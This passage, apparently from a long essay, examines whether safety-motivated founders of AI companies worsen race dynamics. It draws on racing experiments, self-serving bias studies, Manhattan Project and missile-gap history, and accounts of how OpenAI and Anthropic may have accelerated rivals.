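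If she still thought the work worth doing, she could have looked for a way to do it without adding a competitor, perhaps by joining an existing company or by giving away safety research, as in Grace's model. If she found none, she could have let somebody else decide when the new company should stop. OpenAI's Charter contains a promise of roughly this kind. As *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes it, OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. But the promise gives little protection against the curse if OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is value-aligned.

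Such arrangements are easier to make before a company exists. The same paper reports that employees of frontier developers worry that working with competitors on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny. Authorities have some reason for concern. Bostrom and colleagues warn in their 2013 draft that the principle of conformity could help powerful groups coordinate, and give the example of mafia bosses whose cartel survives because none of them breaks ranks. Developers who defer only to one another could protect their profits as well as the public, which is a reason to give outsiders a vote.

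A founder could reply that restraint works only if everyone practises it, because if scrupulous people hold back, unscrupulous people will found the companies instead. In the original model, partial restraint still helps a great deal. If four of the five people defer, the chance of a mistake falls from 58 to 16 percent. That is less reassuring when it matters who acts, because the fifth person may be the worst of them. But the reply assumes that a scrupulous founder would take an unscrupulous founder's place. In practice she would usually be adding a company, and the unscrupulous founder could still start one too.

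## Experiments on racing and on judging one's own side

Game theorists assume that racing developers respond to each other in certain ways, and the argument from the unilateralist's curse depends on the assumption that people misjudge their own projects. Researchers have tested versions of both assumptions, but mostly on students and paid online participants.

### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They were in their late twenties on average, and 44 percent were South African. The experimenters put them in pairs, and each person played a company competing with the other for "technological supremacy". The rules were as follows:

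- In each round, both players choose at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves a player forward 1.5 steps.
- If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
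- Whoever has moved further wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie get 50 each.
- A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A loser runs no risk.

With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds has a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

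Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, but only 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. In the two riskier groups, players therefore do much better if both stay Safe. But a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize, so even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, someone who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who is always Safe can expect about 99 points.

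Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted fewer Unsafe choices at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They added the 10 percent group later, and it had a much larger share of South Africans than the other groups. The gap between it and the others was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

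Before the race, each person chose one of six gambles as a measure of their attitude to risk. The options ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice did not predict who would play Unsafe. A single gamble is a crude measure, but the result fits the idea that a race can be dangerous even if nobody in it is reckless.

The rival's last move mattered more. In a regression that also accounted for the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. But the effect was much smaller, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in another regression that let each pair have its own general level of risk-taking. Players may have been responding more to their rival's overall behavior than to the latest move.

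### Whether the players in front were more careful

The data are more complicated than the study's title, which suggests that players take risks when they fall behind and relax when they are ahead. The table uses the coefficients from the most detailed regression and an assumed 50% chance of choosing Unsafe for a player who is level with the rival after a round in which both chose Safe. That figure roughly fits the overall rate.

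| Choices in the last round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Both Unsafe | 65% | 69% | 73% |

Being ahead was associated with more caution only among players whose last choice was Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. When the analysis doesn't account for the last choice, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe choices overall, but this result is not quite statistically significant.

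Even in the top row, the effect of a lead only just reaches statistical significance, and only when the regression also includes each player's first-round choice. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses and describe them as exploratory.

In *Racing to the precipice*, a leader whose lead is large enough can take every precaution and still win. The experiment doesn't really test this, because players started level and could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, not by being better at research. The experiment is a closer match for a developer that plans to race first and be careful later, and the bottom two rows are discouraging for that plan. Leads also disappeared quickly. If a player one step ahead switched to Safe while the rival kept choosing Unsafe, the two were level after two rounds.

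The game also differed from an AI race in that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. An AI catastrophe would also hurt the losers and everyone outside the race. People might be more careful if they could harm strangers, or less careful because others would bear most of the harm. The players also couldn't talk to each other, make an agreement or call in a regulator.

### Role-playing the companies

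Structured role-playing exercises allow all of that, but with much less control. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and companies such as Google or Baidu that are trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. An independent interviewer asked the three senior facilitators what patterns they had noticed.

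In the games, the companies generally ended up racing. They emphasized safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, and theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Either would leave a careful leader with little lead to give up for safety. When one side won, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Companies usually cooperated only when governments made them, and deception was common even after an agreement. Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate.

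This is weak evidence, because it rests on three people's recollections of games spread over four years. The designers also built the game around conditions resembling a race, so it can't show how often companies would race under other conditions. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an account of the exercise after its first 30 events, also lists education and "shared visions for beneficial AI" among the hoped-for benefits. The most interesting finding is that companies talk about safety more than they practise it, but the players may only have been acting as they expected an AI company to act.

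### One set of evidence, two sides

Neither the race experiment nor the role-play measured whether people think their own side is the careful one. Economists and psychologists have studied such judgments for decades in other settings. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff randomly assigned 98 business students to be plaintiffs or defendants in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Everyone read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge who had read them would award, with a reward for accuracy.

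Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and the students' results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class.

On average, the plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $21,800 more than the defendants did, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. The students were assigned their sides at random, so the gap arose because their roles changed how they read the evidence, not because they differed in knowledge or character.

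In half of the pairs, the experimenters first asked each student to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap in these pairs was only about $4,700, and 4 percent failed to settle. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that students in such experiments may pick up on what the experimenters want. But in their earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

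A founder who has read a lot about self-serving bias may therefore be no less prone to it. Sutskever and Brockman did something closer to the exercise that worked when they wrote in 2017 that the prospect of money had affected their decisions.

The bias also affects people's sense of what is fair. In an experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe, people were told that one worker had been paid $25 for seven hours and were asked what another should get for ten. On average, they said $35.24 if they were the ten-hour worker, but $30.29 if someone else was. Similarly, when students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football match between their universities, each team's supporters counted fewer fouls by that team than the other side's supporters did. Employees are in much the same position when they compare their own company's safety lapses with a rival's.

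Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also found self-serving judgments of fairness among professionals, in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They trace the bias to people weighing information selectively. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at twelve American law schools, write that earlier research had found the same tendencies in lawyers and law students who represented a client.

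### Predicting one's own good behaviour

The argument for racing ahead in order to be safe also requires a company to predict that it will use its lead for safety. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) examines why people typically think they are more likely than their peers to behave generously. It offers two possible explanations, that people have too low an opinion of others or that they have too high an opinion of themselves.

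An article in The Psychologist (2014) describes studies in which researchers ask people how likely they are to give to charity, cooperate with a partner in an experiment or vote in an election, and then ask the same about their peers. It reports that people consistently rate their own chances much higher, but that their forecasts for their peers are more accurate than their forecasts for themselves. This suggests that much of the error is in how people judge themselves. If the same is true of companies, a board that wants to know what it will do with a lead should ask what a typical company would do in its place.

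In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) tried to measure how much of people's good opinion of themselves is unreasonable. Their main analysis covered 270 people recruited online, who rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits from 1 to 7. They gave themselves 5.9 for honesty and 6.1 for trustworthiness, and gave the average person 4.4 and 4.3.

Some of that gap is defensible. People know less about strangers than about themselves, so a sensible guess about the average person will be closer to the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay used the similarity between people's self-ratings to calculate how a reasonable person would have rated herself, given her rating of the average person. They treated anything beyond that as irrational.

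For moral traits, nearly the whole gap was irrational. The irrational part averaged 1.11 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a large effect, and 90 percent of the participants showed it. It was smaller for traits such as competence and determination, at 0.79 standard deviations, and absent for traits such as warmth. People tend to flatter themselves most about qualities that are desirable but vague, such as being a "careful" or "responsible" developer.

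The calculation relies on people's ratings of themselves, so it can't show who is really honest. In *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, the same two psychologists, Tappin and McKay, therefore compared the ratings with behaviour. They ran two studies of just over 800 people each, with the analyses planned in advance. The irrational sense of superiority was about as large as before. But people who felt more superior were no more or less trusting, trustworthy or fair than others when dividing small sums of money with strangers.

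Other experiments have found a connection between how people judge others and how they behave. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* cites one in which people behaved better after criticizing somebody else. On the whole, though, a strong feeling of being the responsible one is weak evidence that a person is responsible.

The second Tappin and McKay paper also gives a reason people might underestimate others. People who trust the wrong person discover their mistake, but those who wrongly distrust someone never do. Likewise, a developer that refuses to slow down because it expects its rivals to cheat will never learn whether they would have slowed down too. Whether a founder overrates her own company or underrates its rivals, she will overestimate d, how much safer it would be for her company to win.

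Moore and Small (2007) found that people think they are above average at easy tasks and below average at difficult ones. Making advanced AI safe is difficult, so engineers might doubt their own ability to do it while believing they care more about it than their competitors do. Moore and Small also found that both errors grow when people have accurate information about their own performance and shrink when they have accurate information about other people's. This is another reason to let outsiders report on every developer's safety work.

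### From volunteers to companies

The stakes in these studies were tiny. A win in the race paid £2, the lawsuit affected part of a grade, and the strangers who shared money started with 20 or 30 cents. Executives have far more at stake, which gives them more reason to check whether they are fooling themselves but also more to gain from a flattering answer. The teachers' contracts are some evidence that the bias persists with larger sums, though these were still far smaller than the sums AI companies handle.

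Most participants also decided alone, within minutes. A company has a board, lawyers and employees who can argue for months, and it could require a written list of the weaknesses in its own case before any major decision. Such discussion helps less if everyone joined because they already believed the company was the careful one. People choose their employer, whereas the business students were assigned a side. An employee who thought a company was careful before applying didn't get that opinion from working there, although the salary on offer may have influenced it.

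These experiments don't show that any particular developer is wrong about itself. In the lawsuit experiment, one student in nearly every pair must have guessed closer to the judge's award, even though both were subject to the same bias. The experiments also give no reason to think that critics of AI companies, who have a side too, are immune to it.

Still, suppose that one of five developers is the most careful and knows it, while each of the other four has a 90 percent chance of believing the same about itself. A developer with that belief then has about a 22 percent chance of being the most careful, compared with 20 percent for one picked at random. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing from hearing a developer say that it is the most careful.

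## Past arms races begun for fear of a worse winner

During the Second World War, physicists built the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build it first. In the late 1950s, American defence analysts called for a rapid build-up of long-range missiles because they thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. Both groups overestimated their rival. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe both cases in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), partly to warn about claims of an AI race with China.

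Others take the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, as a model to follow. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme along the same lines to acquire AGI, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

### The German bomb

The case for building an atomic bomb before a rival did was unusually strong in 1939. German scientists had just become the first to split a heavy atom, and Germany was about to start a war. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging the United States to work on chain reactions.

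Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, said he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate (quoted in Miller, 2005, *leaving manhatten project*). He never intended anybody to use it, even against the Germans.

The fear peaked in the middle of 1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had seen no intelligence about German work but assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew, and he also wanted his own programme to go faster.

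That same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme. Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), gives three reasons. German experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The arms industry needed the materials and workers for other things. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

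The Allies found this out gradually:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't accept this as final while any definite possibility remained that it was wrong.
- By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was telling congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense.
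- In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to inspect German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one.

Preston (2017) stresses that the Allies didn't know there was no threat of a German bomb until shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. They weren't certain before then, but for more than a year the evidence had suggested that there was no threat. Groves wanted proof that no German bomb existed, which was almost impossible to get during the war. An AI developer that will slow down only when it is sure no rival is close is demanding similar proof.

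The American project neither deterred nor provoked Germany, whose experts thought it very unlikely that anybody else would succeed. It had much more effect on the Soviet Union, whose spies stole enough from the Manhattan Project to help their country test a bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. A reader who commented on the Bulletin article points out that the Allies had two other ways to stop a German bomb, and used both. They sabotaged the production in Norway of heavy water, which Germany needed for its research, and won the war before Germany could build a bomb.

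### Why the work went on

Rotblat joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944. That March, as he recalls in *Rotblat Account*, Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. He left at the end of the year, once it was clear Germany had abandoned its project. He later told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the Alsos findings had decided the matter. He seems to have been the only scientist to leave for this reason.

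Before he left, security officers accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and produced a thick file as evidence. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still made him promise not to tell anyone why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues never heard the argument that might have led some of them to follow him.

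Rotblat asked others, then and later, why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists weren't troubled by the question. This is one man's recollection, forty years later, of people who had made the opposite choice. But CERN Courier also reports that few people in the laboratory questioned whether to continue, even though it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

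By then the project's purpose had changed from deterring a country that might have the bomb to attacking one that didn't. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender, but the petition never reached him. The government had needed the scientists to build the bomb, but they had very little say in how it was used. Founders who expect to control what their company does with a lead could find themselves in the same position, especially if they depend on investors.

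### Four years with a monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, the kind of lead that many people now want in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead over China, the United States could "cash in" part of it for extra safety work, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The nuclear monopoly is the closest thing to a test of this plan.

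In June 1946 the American representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish violators, with no country having a veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the inspections worked out afterwards. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk, and the negotiations failed. Belfield cites historians who blame America's lack of interest as well as Stalin's distrust.

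The United States, however, never used its lead to slow down. It tested two bombs in the Pacific within six weeks of Baruch's speech, and its stockpile grew from a handful to well over a hundred by the end of 1949. A developer that calls for a treaty while training its next model at full speed is doing much the same thing. The Americans did show restraint in another way, by not attacking the Soviet Union while it couldn't strike back in kind. That matters a great deal to who should hold a dangerous technology, but it didn't provide any extra time to make the technology safer.

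American officials also overestimated how long their lead would last, predicting that the Soviets would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb. Anyone who had planned to race for the first half of that decade and be careful in the second would have lost the lead before the careful half began. After the Soviet test, the American government decided to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, three leading Manhattan Project scientists, strongly opposed building it but worked on the programme after losing the argument.

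Belfield suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb might have arrived about a decade later, after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control might have been easier to achieve. This is possible, but two hostile governments might instead have started racing at the same time, with neither far enough ahead to feel safe proposing it.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November a panel of experts warned the American government of a coming "missile gap". The danger was that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

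In the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he had decided in 1958 against a large build-up.

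The Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, stood to gain from the high estimates. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so they weren't disinterested either, but they were more sceptical and closer to the truth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares such episodes with today's lobbying by technology companies, which also have privileged information and an interest in making a foreign threat look large.

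Not everyone who made this mistake did so out of self-interest. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on the problem at RAND in the late 1950s. According to the memoir that *Are you really in a race?* quotes, he worked 70-hour weeks and didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. When his former professor accused him of selling out for a high salary, he answered that he would gladly do the work for nothing. Ellsberg came to think that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe by working conscientiously on an illusory threat. Their clearances had made this harder to notice, because they trusted estimates that outsiders weren't allowed to see.

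The United States kept building missiles after the new estimate, even though four Soviet missiles and a ten-to-one American advantage gave it an excellent reason to stop. It had deployed about a thousand ICBMs by 1967. Belfield thinks the false alarm led to large missile forces around five years earlier than otherwise, since the Soviets began their own build-up about that much later.

It is harder to say how far the Americans caused the Soviet build-up. In a speech in October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, revealed that the United States knew it was ahead. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. Belfield also treats the largest nuclear test in history, nine days after the speech, as part of the Soviet response, but Khrushchev had announced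 that test before Gilpatric spoke. War on the Rocks cites several Cold War studies prompted by concern that American arms policy had become deeply flawed because of the idea that each side was merely reacting to the other. If the Soviets would have built their missiles anyway, the American mistake was expensive but did less to cause the arms race.

One benefit of the period was that scholars at Harvard and MIT worked out much of the theory of arms control around 1960, and several later joined the government. But the United States used none of its lead to slow the race, and the superpowers didn't sign their first agreement to limit these weapons until 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. This fits the model in which companies can keep pace with safety only once they are level with each other.

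### What hindsight leaves out

Belfield and Ruhl concede that American scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942, given what they knew. A reader of Belfield's earlier essay argued more forcefully that decision-makers who can't see a rival's laboratory have to weigh the possible outcomes. One was a Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons, and the reader thought even a modest chance of that was worth a great deal of money to prevent.

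Belfield accepts this defence of the decision to start, but replies that better information arrived in 1944 and 1961 and didn't stop either build-up. The argument is also weaker for founders of AI companies. In the entry formula, d was enormous for the physicists because a Nazi victory would have been so much worse than an Allied one. It was smaller for Altman when he proposed in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AI first, because he was comparing two groups of Californian engineers.

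Others defend the result as well as the decision, arguing that nuclear weapons in American hands prevented a third world war. In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995), Rotblat replied that the absence of a world war doesn't show what prevented it. He compared the argument to a man's claim that his ancient ancestors must have had wireless because he dug and found no telegraph wire. He added that nuclear weapons nearly caused a world war in 1962.

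He was right that nobody can prove the claim, though nobody can disprove it either. Most versions also credit deterrence, which for most of the Cold War worked between two sides that could each destroy the other, so they support a balance of power at least as much as a lead.

The two cases may not be typical. Belfield says he chose them as cautionary tales and doesn't claim to know which kind of mistake is more common. He mentions a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and only 93 were ever built. But the Americans underestimated the Soviets when they predicted that an atomic bomb would take them a decade, and Britain may have judged the battleship race before the First World War correctly.

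Biological warfare is his most troubling example for advocates of restraint. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviets assumed the Americans were cheating, and secretly built the largest such programme in history. If a country or company stops without letting its rivals check that it has, they may not hold back in return.

### Companies and countries

Rivals in AI are much easier to detect than the German bomb program was. American developers sell their models to the public, so it doesn't take an intelligence effort like the Alsos mission to learn that OpenAI is training large models. But a developer can easily misjudge how careful its rivals are and how they would respond if it slowed down.

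The older warning applies better to the race between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China isn't obviously racing towards superintelligence, but might feel forced to if Americans keep saying it is. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl also reassured readers that America and its allies were well ahead in chips, research and talent. That is less reassuring now, because Chinese models are sometimes only six months behind, by Amodei's figures.

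AI is also harder to measure than weapons. CEPA observes that people could follow earlier arms races by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. The missile gap shows that experts can badly miscount even these, and a rival can fake progress in software more easily than it can fake a missile base.

However, companies are subject to a government. When Baruch's negotiations failed, no higher authority could impose a bargain on the two superpowers. If American AI companies can't agree to slow down, Congress could make them all do so, even if the same law couldn't bind their competitors in China. The failure of arms control in 1946 is therefore a poor reason to think that companies in one country can't be restrained.

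The danger is also different, because an ordinary bomb mainly threatens the enemy, while an AI that escapes control threatens its maker as well. This is why Grace's payoffs for AI differ from those of an arms race. The closest parallel in the Manhattan Project was the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. American physicists calculated that this wouldn't happen, but AI developers have no comparable calculation for a system more capable than its makers.

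Shared danger can also make rivals more willing to help each other. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorization. Neither government wanted a rogue officer on the other side to start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that rivals will also share methods of keeping AI under control, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States could share its technology without giving up any missiles, so the precedent is much stronger evidence for sharing safety methods than for slowing down.

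## Whether safety-minded developers sped up the field

An AI developer can speed up rivals it never meant to help, as the Manhattan Project did when its secrets helped the Soviet Union. In the entry formula, *a* is the resulting danger. Estimating *a* requires first guessing how fast those rivals would have moved on their own.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The case that safety-minded developers sped up the field begins with work done at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei helped lead the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 there, and Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) calls GPT-3 "the seeds of ChatGPT".

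Safety research was one of the reasons for building these models. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI*, her history of OpenAI, that Amodei's team wanted to train AI systems on human feedback and first used people's judgments to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. To extend this work, the team needed a model that could hold a conversation about human values. So Amodei began working with Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1, and safety researchers trained larger and larger versions. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

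GPT-2 also helped OpenAI secure funding for its successor. In 2019 Microsoft was considering a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, and Hao says Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft who needed convincing. Gates wanted a model that could digest books and help with research. OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which impressed him just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft then supplied a computer with 10,000 advanced chips, at a time when a few dozen was considered a lot. Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Altman, Sutskever and Brockman backed him.

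In January 2020 Amodei and nine co-authors published "scaling laws", which predict how much a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Several of the co-authors later helped found Anthropic. The paper describing GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, followed in May. Amodei had wanted to get ahead and then use the time before release, but OpenAI showed its rivals how to catch up by publishing these papers.

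Defenders reply that others would have scaled up language models anyway. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and in October 2019 Google released a model with 11 billion parameters. Microsoft announced one with 17 billion the following February. The largest models had grown about elevenfold in the year since GPT-2. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, about nine months after OpenAI did. But both models came after GPT-2, and Microsoft had just invested in OpenAI, so OpenAI's influence may explain part of the trend.

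Hao's reporting suggests a longer delay. After GPT-3, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from their researchers. DeepMind put more resources into language models, while Chinese companies treated them as one research project among many. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology without a clear use.

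This is good evidence that no competitor was about to do the same thing on the same scale, but weaker evidence about how long the delay would have lasted. The same executives might have been persuaded a year or two later by seeing a cheaper or smaller model. OpenAI might also have scaled up without Amodei, because Sutskever was keen to test the idea and Altman wanted to take the biggest risk possible. Still, GPT-3 was probably larger and came earlier because of the safety researchers.

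### The release of ChatGPT

Most of the money came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Safety research had also contributed to ChatGPT. OpenAI made the model useful in conversation by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Amodei, Paul Christiano and others had developed further in 2017. Christiano has since argued that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making later progress more abrupt.

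Anthropic may also have affected the timing of ChatGPT's release. In Hao's account, OpenAI hurried to release it because of rumours that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. Anthropic had one, Claude, but was holding it back. If Hao is right, a developer can speed up a rival without releasing its own model, because the rival reacts to the release it expects.

The rumours about Anthropic probably had a small effect and may have brought the boom forward by three or four months. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so it would probably have had an impressive chatbot on the market by then even without the rumours.

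ChatGPT had a much larger effect on rivals. Google's leaders declared a "code red", merged the company's two main AI groups into Google DeepMind, and assigned it to develop Gemini. Mark Zuckerberg regretted having stayed out, and he committed Meta's full resources to competing. Chinese companies and investors began funding enormous models once they could see how to earn the money back.

This claim has the best evidence of any about acceleration. Google and Meta already had the researchers and the money in 2020, but their leaders still said no. Google had even built its own chatbots without releasing them to the public. By early 2023, however, a competitor had more than 100 million users. Another product might have had the same effect later, but it is hard to believe that Google would have reorganized its research that spring without ChatGPT.

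Amodei had left OpenAI two years earlier, so OpenAI, not Anthropic, was responsible for most of this effect. That is awkward for OpenAI's founders, who started the company because they distrusted Google and then gave Google a reason to move faster.

### The dispute over pushing the frontier

In 2022 Anthropic was tiny compared with Google, so it could reasonably claim that it sped up the field very little, especially if it never released anything better than what its rivals had already released. In *Core views*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish its work on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up progress.

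A year later it released Claude 3 and said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Some people felt misled. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen both said that conversations with Amodei had left them with the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier with its releases. The company's defenders replied that it had never made such a commitment in public.

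The defenders have a point, because investors who read Anthropic's fundraising document can't have expected the company to stay behind. TechCrunch reported in 2023 that Anthropic told investors in the document that it planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That same year, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic's belief that a company needs to build cutting-edge models to lead on safety.

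Both sides could be right if Anthropic meant to build the best models for research but release only the second-best. That policy would make sense, because rivals can't try to match a model that nobody outside the company has used. But the rumours about Claude suggest that it might not have worked perfectly. If this was the policy, the release of Claude 3 ended it. There is no published commitment to compare that release with, so the charge that Anthropic broke a promise is unproven. But if Amodei let early supporters believe that Anthropic would stay behind, they underestimated Anthropic's *a*.

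Claude 3 probably didn't speed up its rivals much by itself, since GPT-4 was already a year old and OpenAI was surely working on something better. Anthropic's later commercial success is more likely to have made rivals hurry, because OpenAI or Google has to win back every customer it gains. By Big Technology's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Its small size is therefore a good defence against the charge that it sped up the field in 2022, but a poor one by 2025.

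In November 2026, Amodei conceded that being ahead also accelerates the field. He had little to gain by saying so, since Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, but he didn't estimate the size of the effect.

### How a leader's methods reach its followers

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that a leader's progress often helps its competitors catch up. They are writing about the United States and China, but most of their examples involve companies. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built some of its models on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek did so well.

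Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, but the release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Before o1, the American lead depended largely on having more chips. Arbel and Tokson think o1 moved the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate with fewer chips.

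Four months is so short that DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea. It previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, only ten weeks after o1 appeared. Copying explains some of the speed, but two groups following the same published research can also reach the same result at about the same time. Anthropic released its own reasoning model after both o1 and DeepSeek's model, so it wasn't the source of whatever o1 revealed.

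Distillation leaves clearer evidence. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic can't control how such companies will use what they learn, however careful it is.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few companies and countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those industries depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while knowledge about AI spreads much faster through papers, public access to models and departing employees.

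A follower that copies an existing model shrinks the leader's lead, though it doesn't necessarily make the next, more capable model arrive sooner. *Racing to the precipice* describes a race in which the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. The spread of methods can therefore raise the risk even if the best models arrive no earlier.

### Starting while chips were scarce

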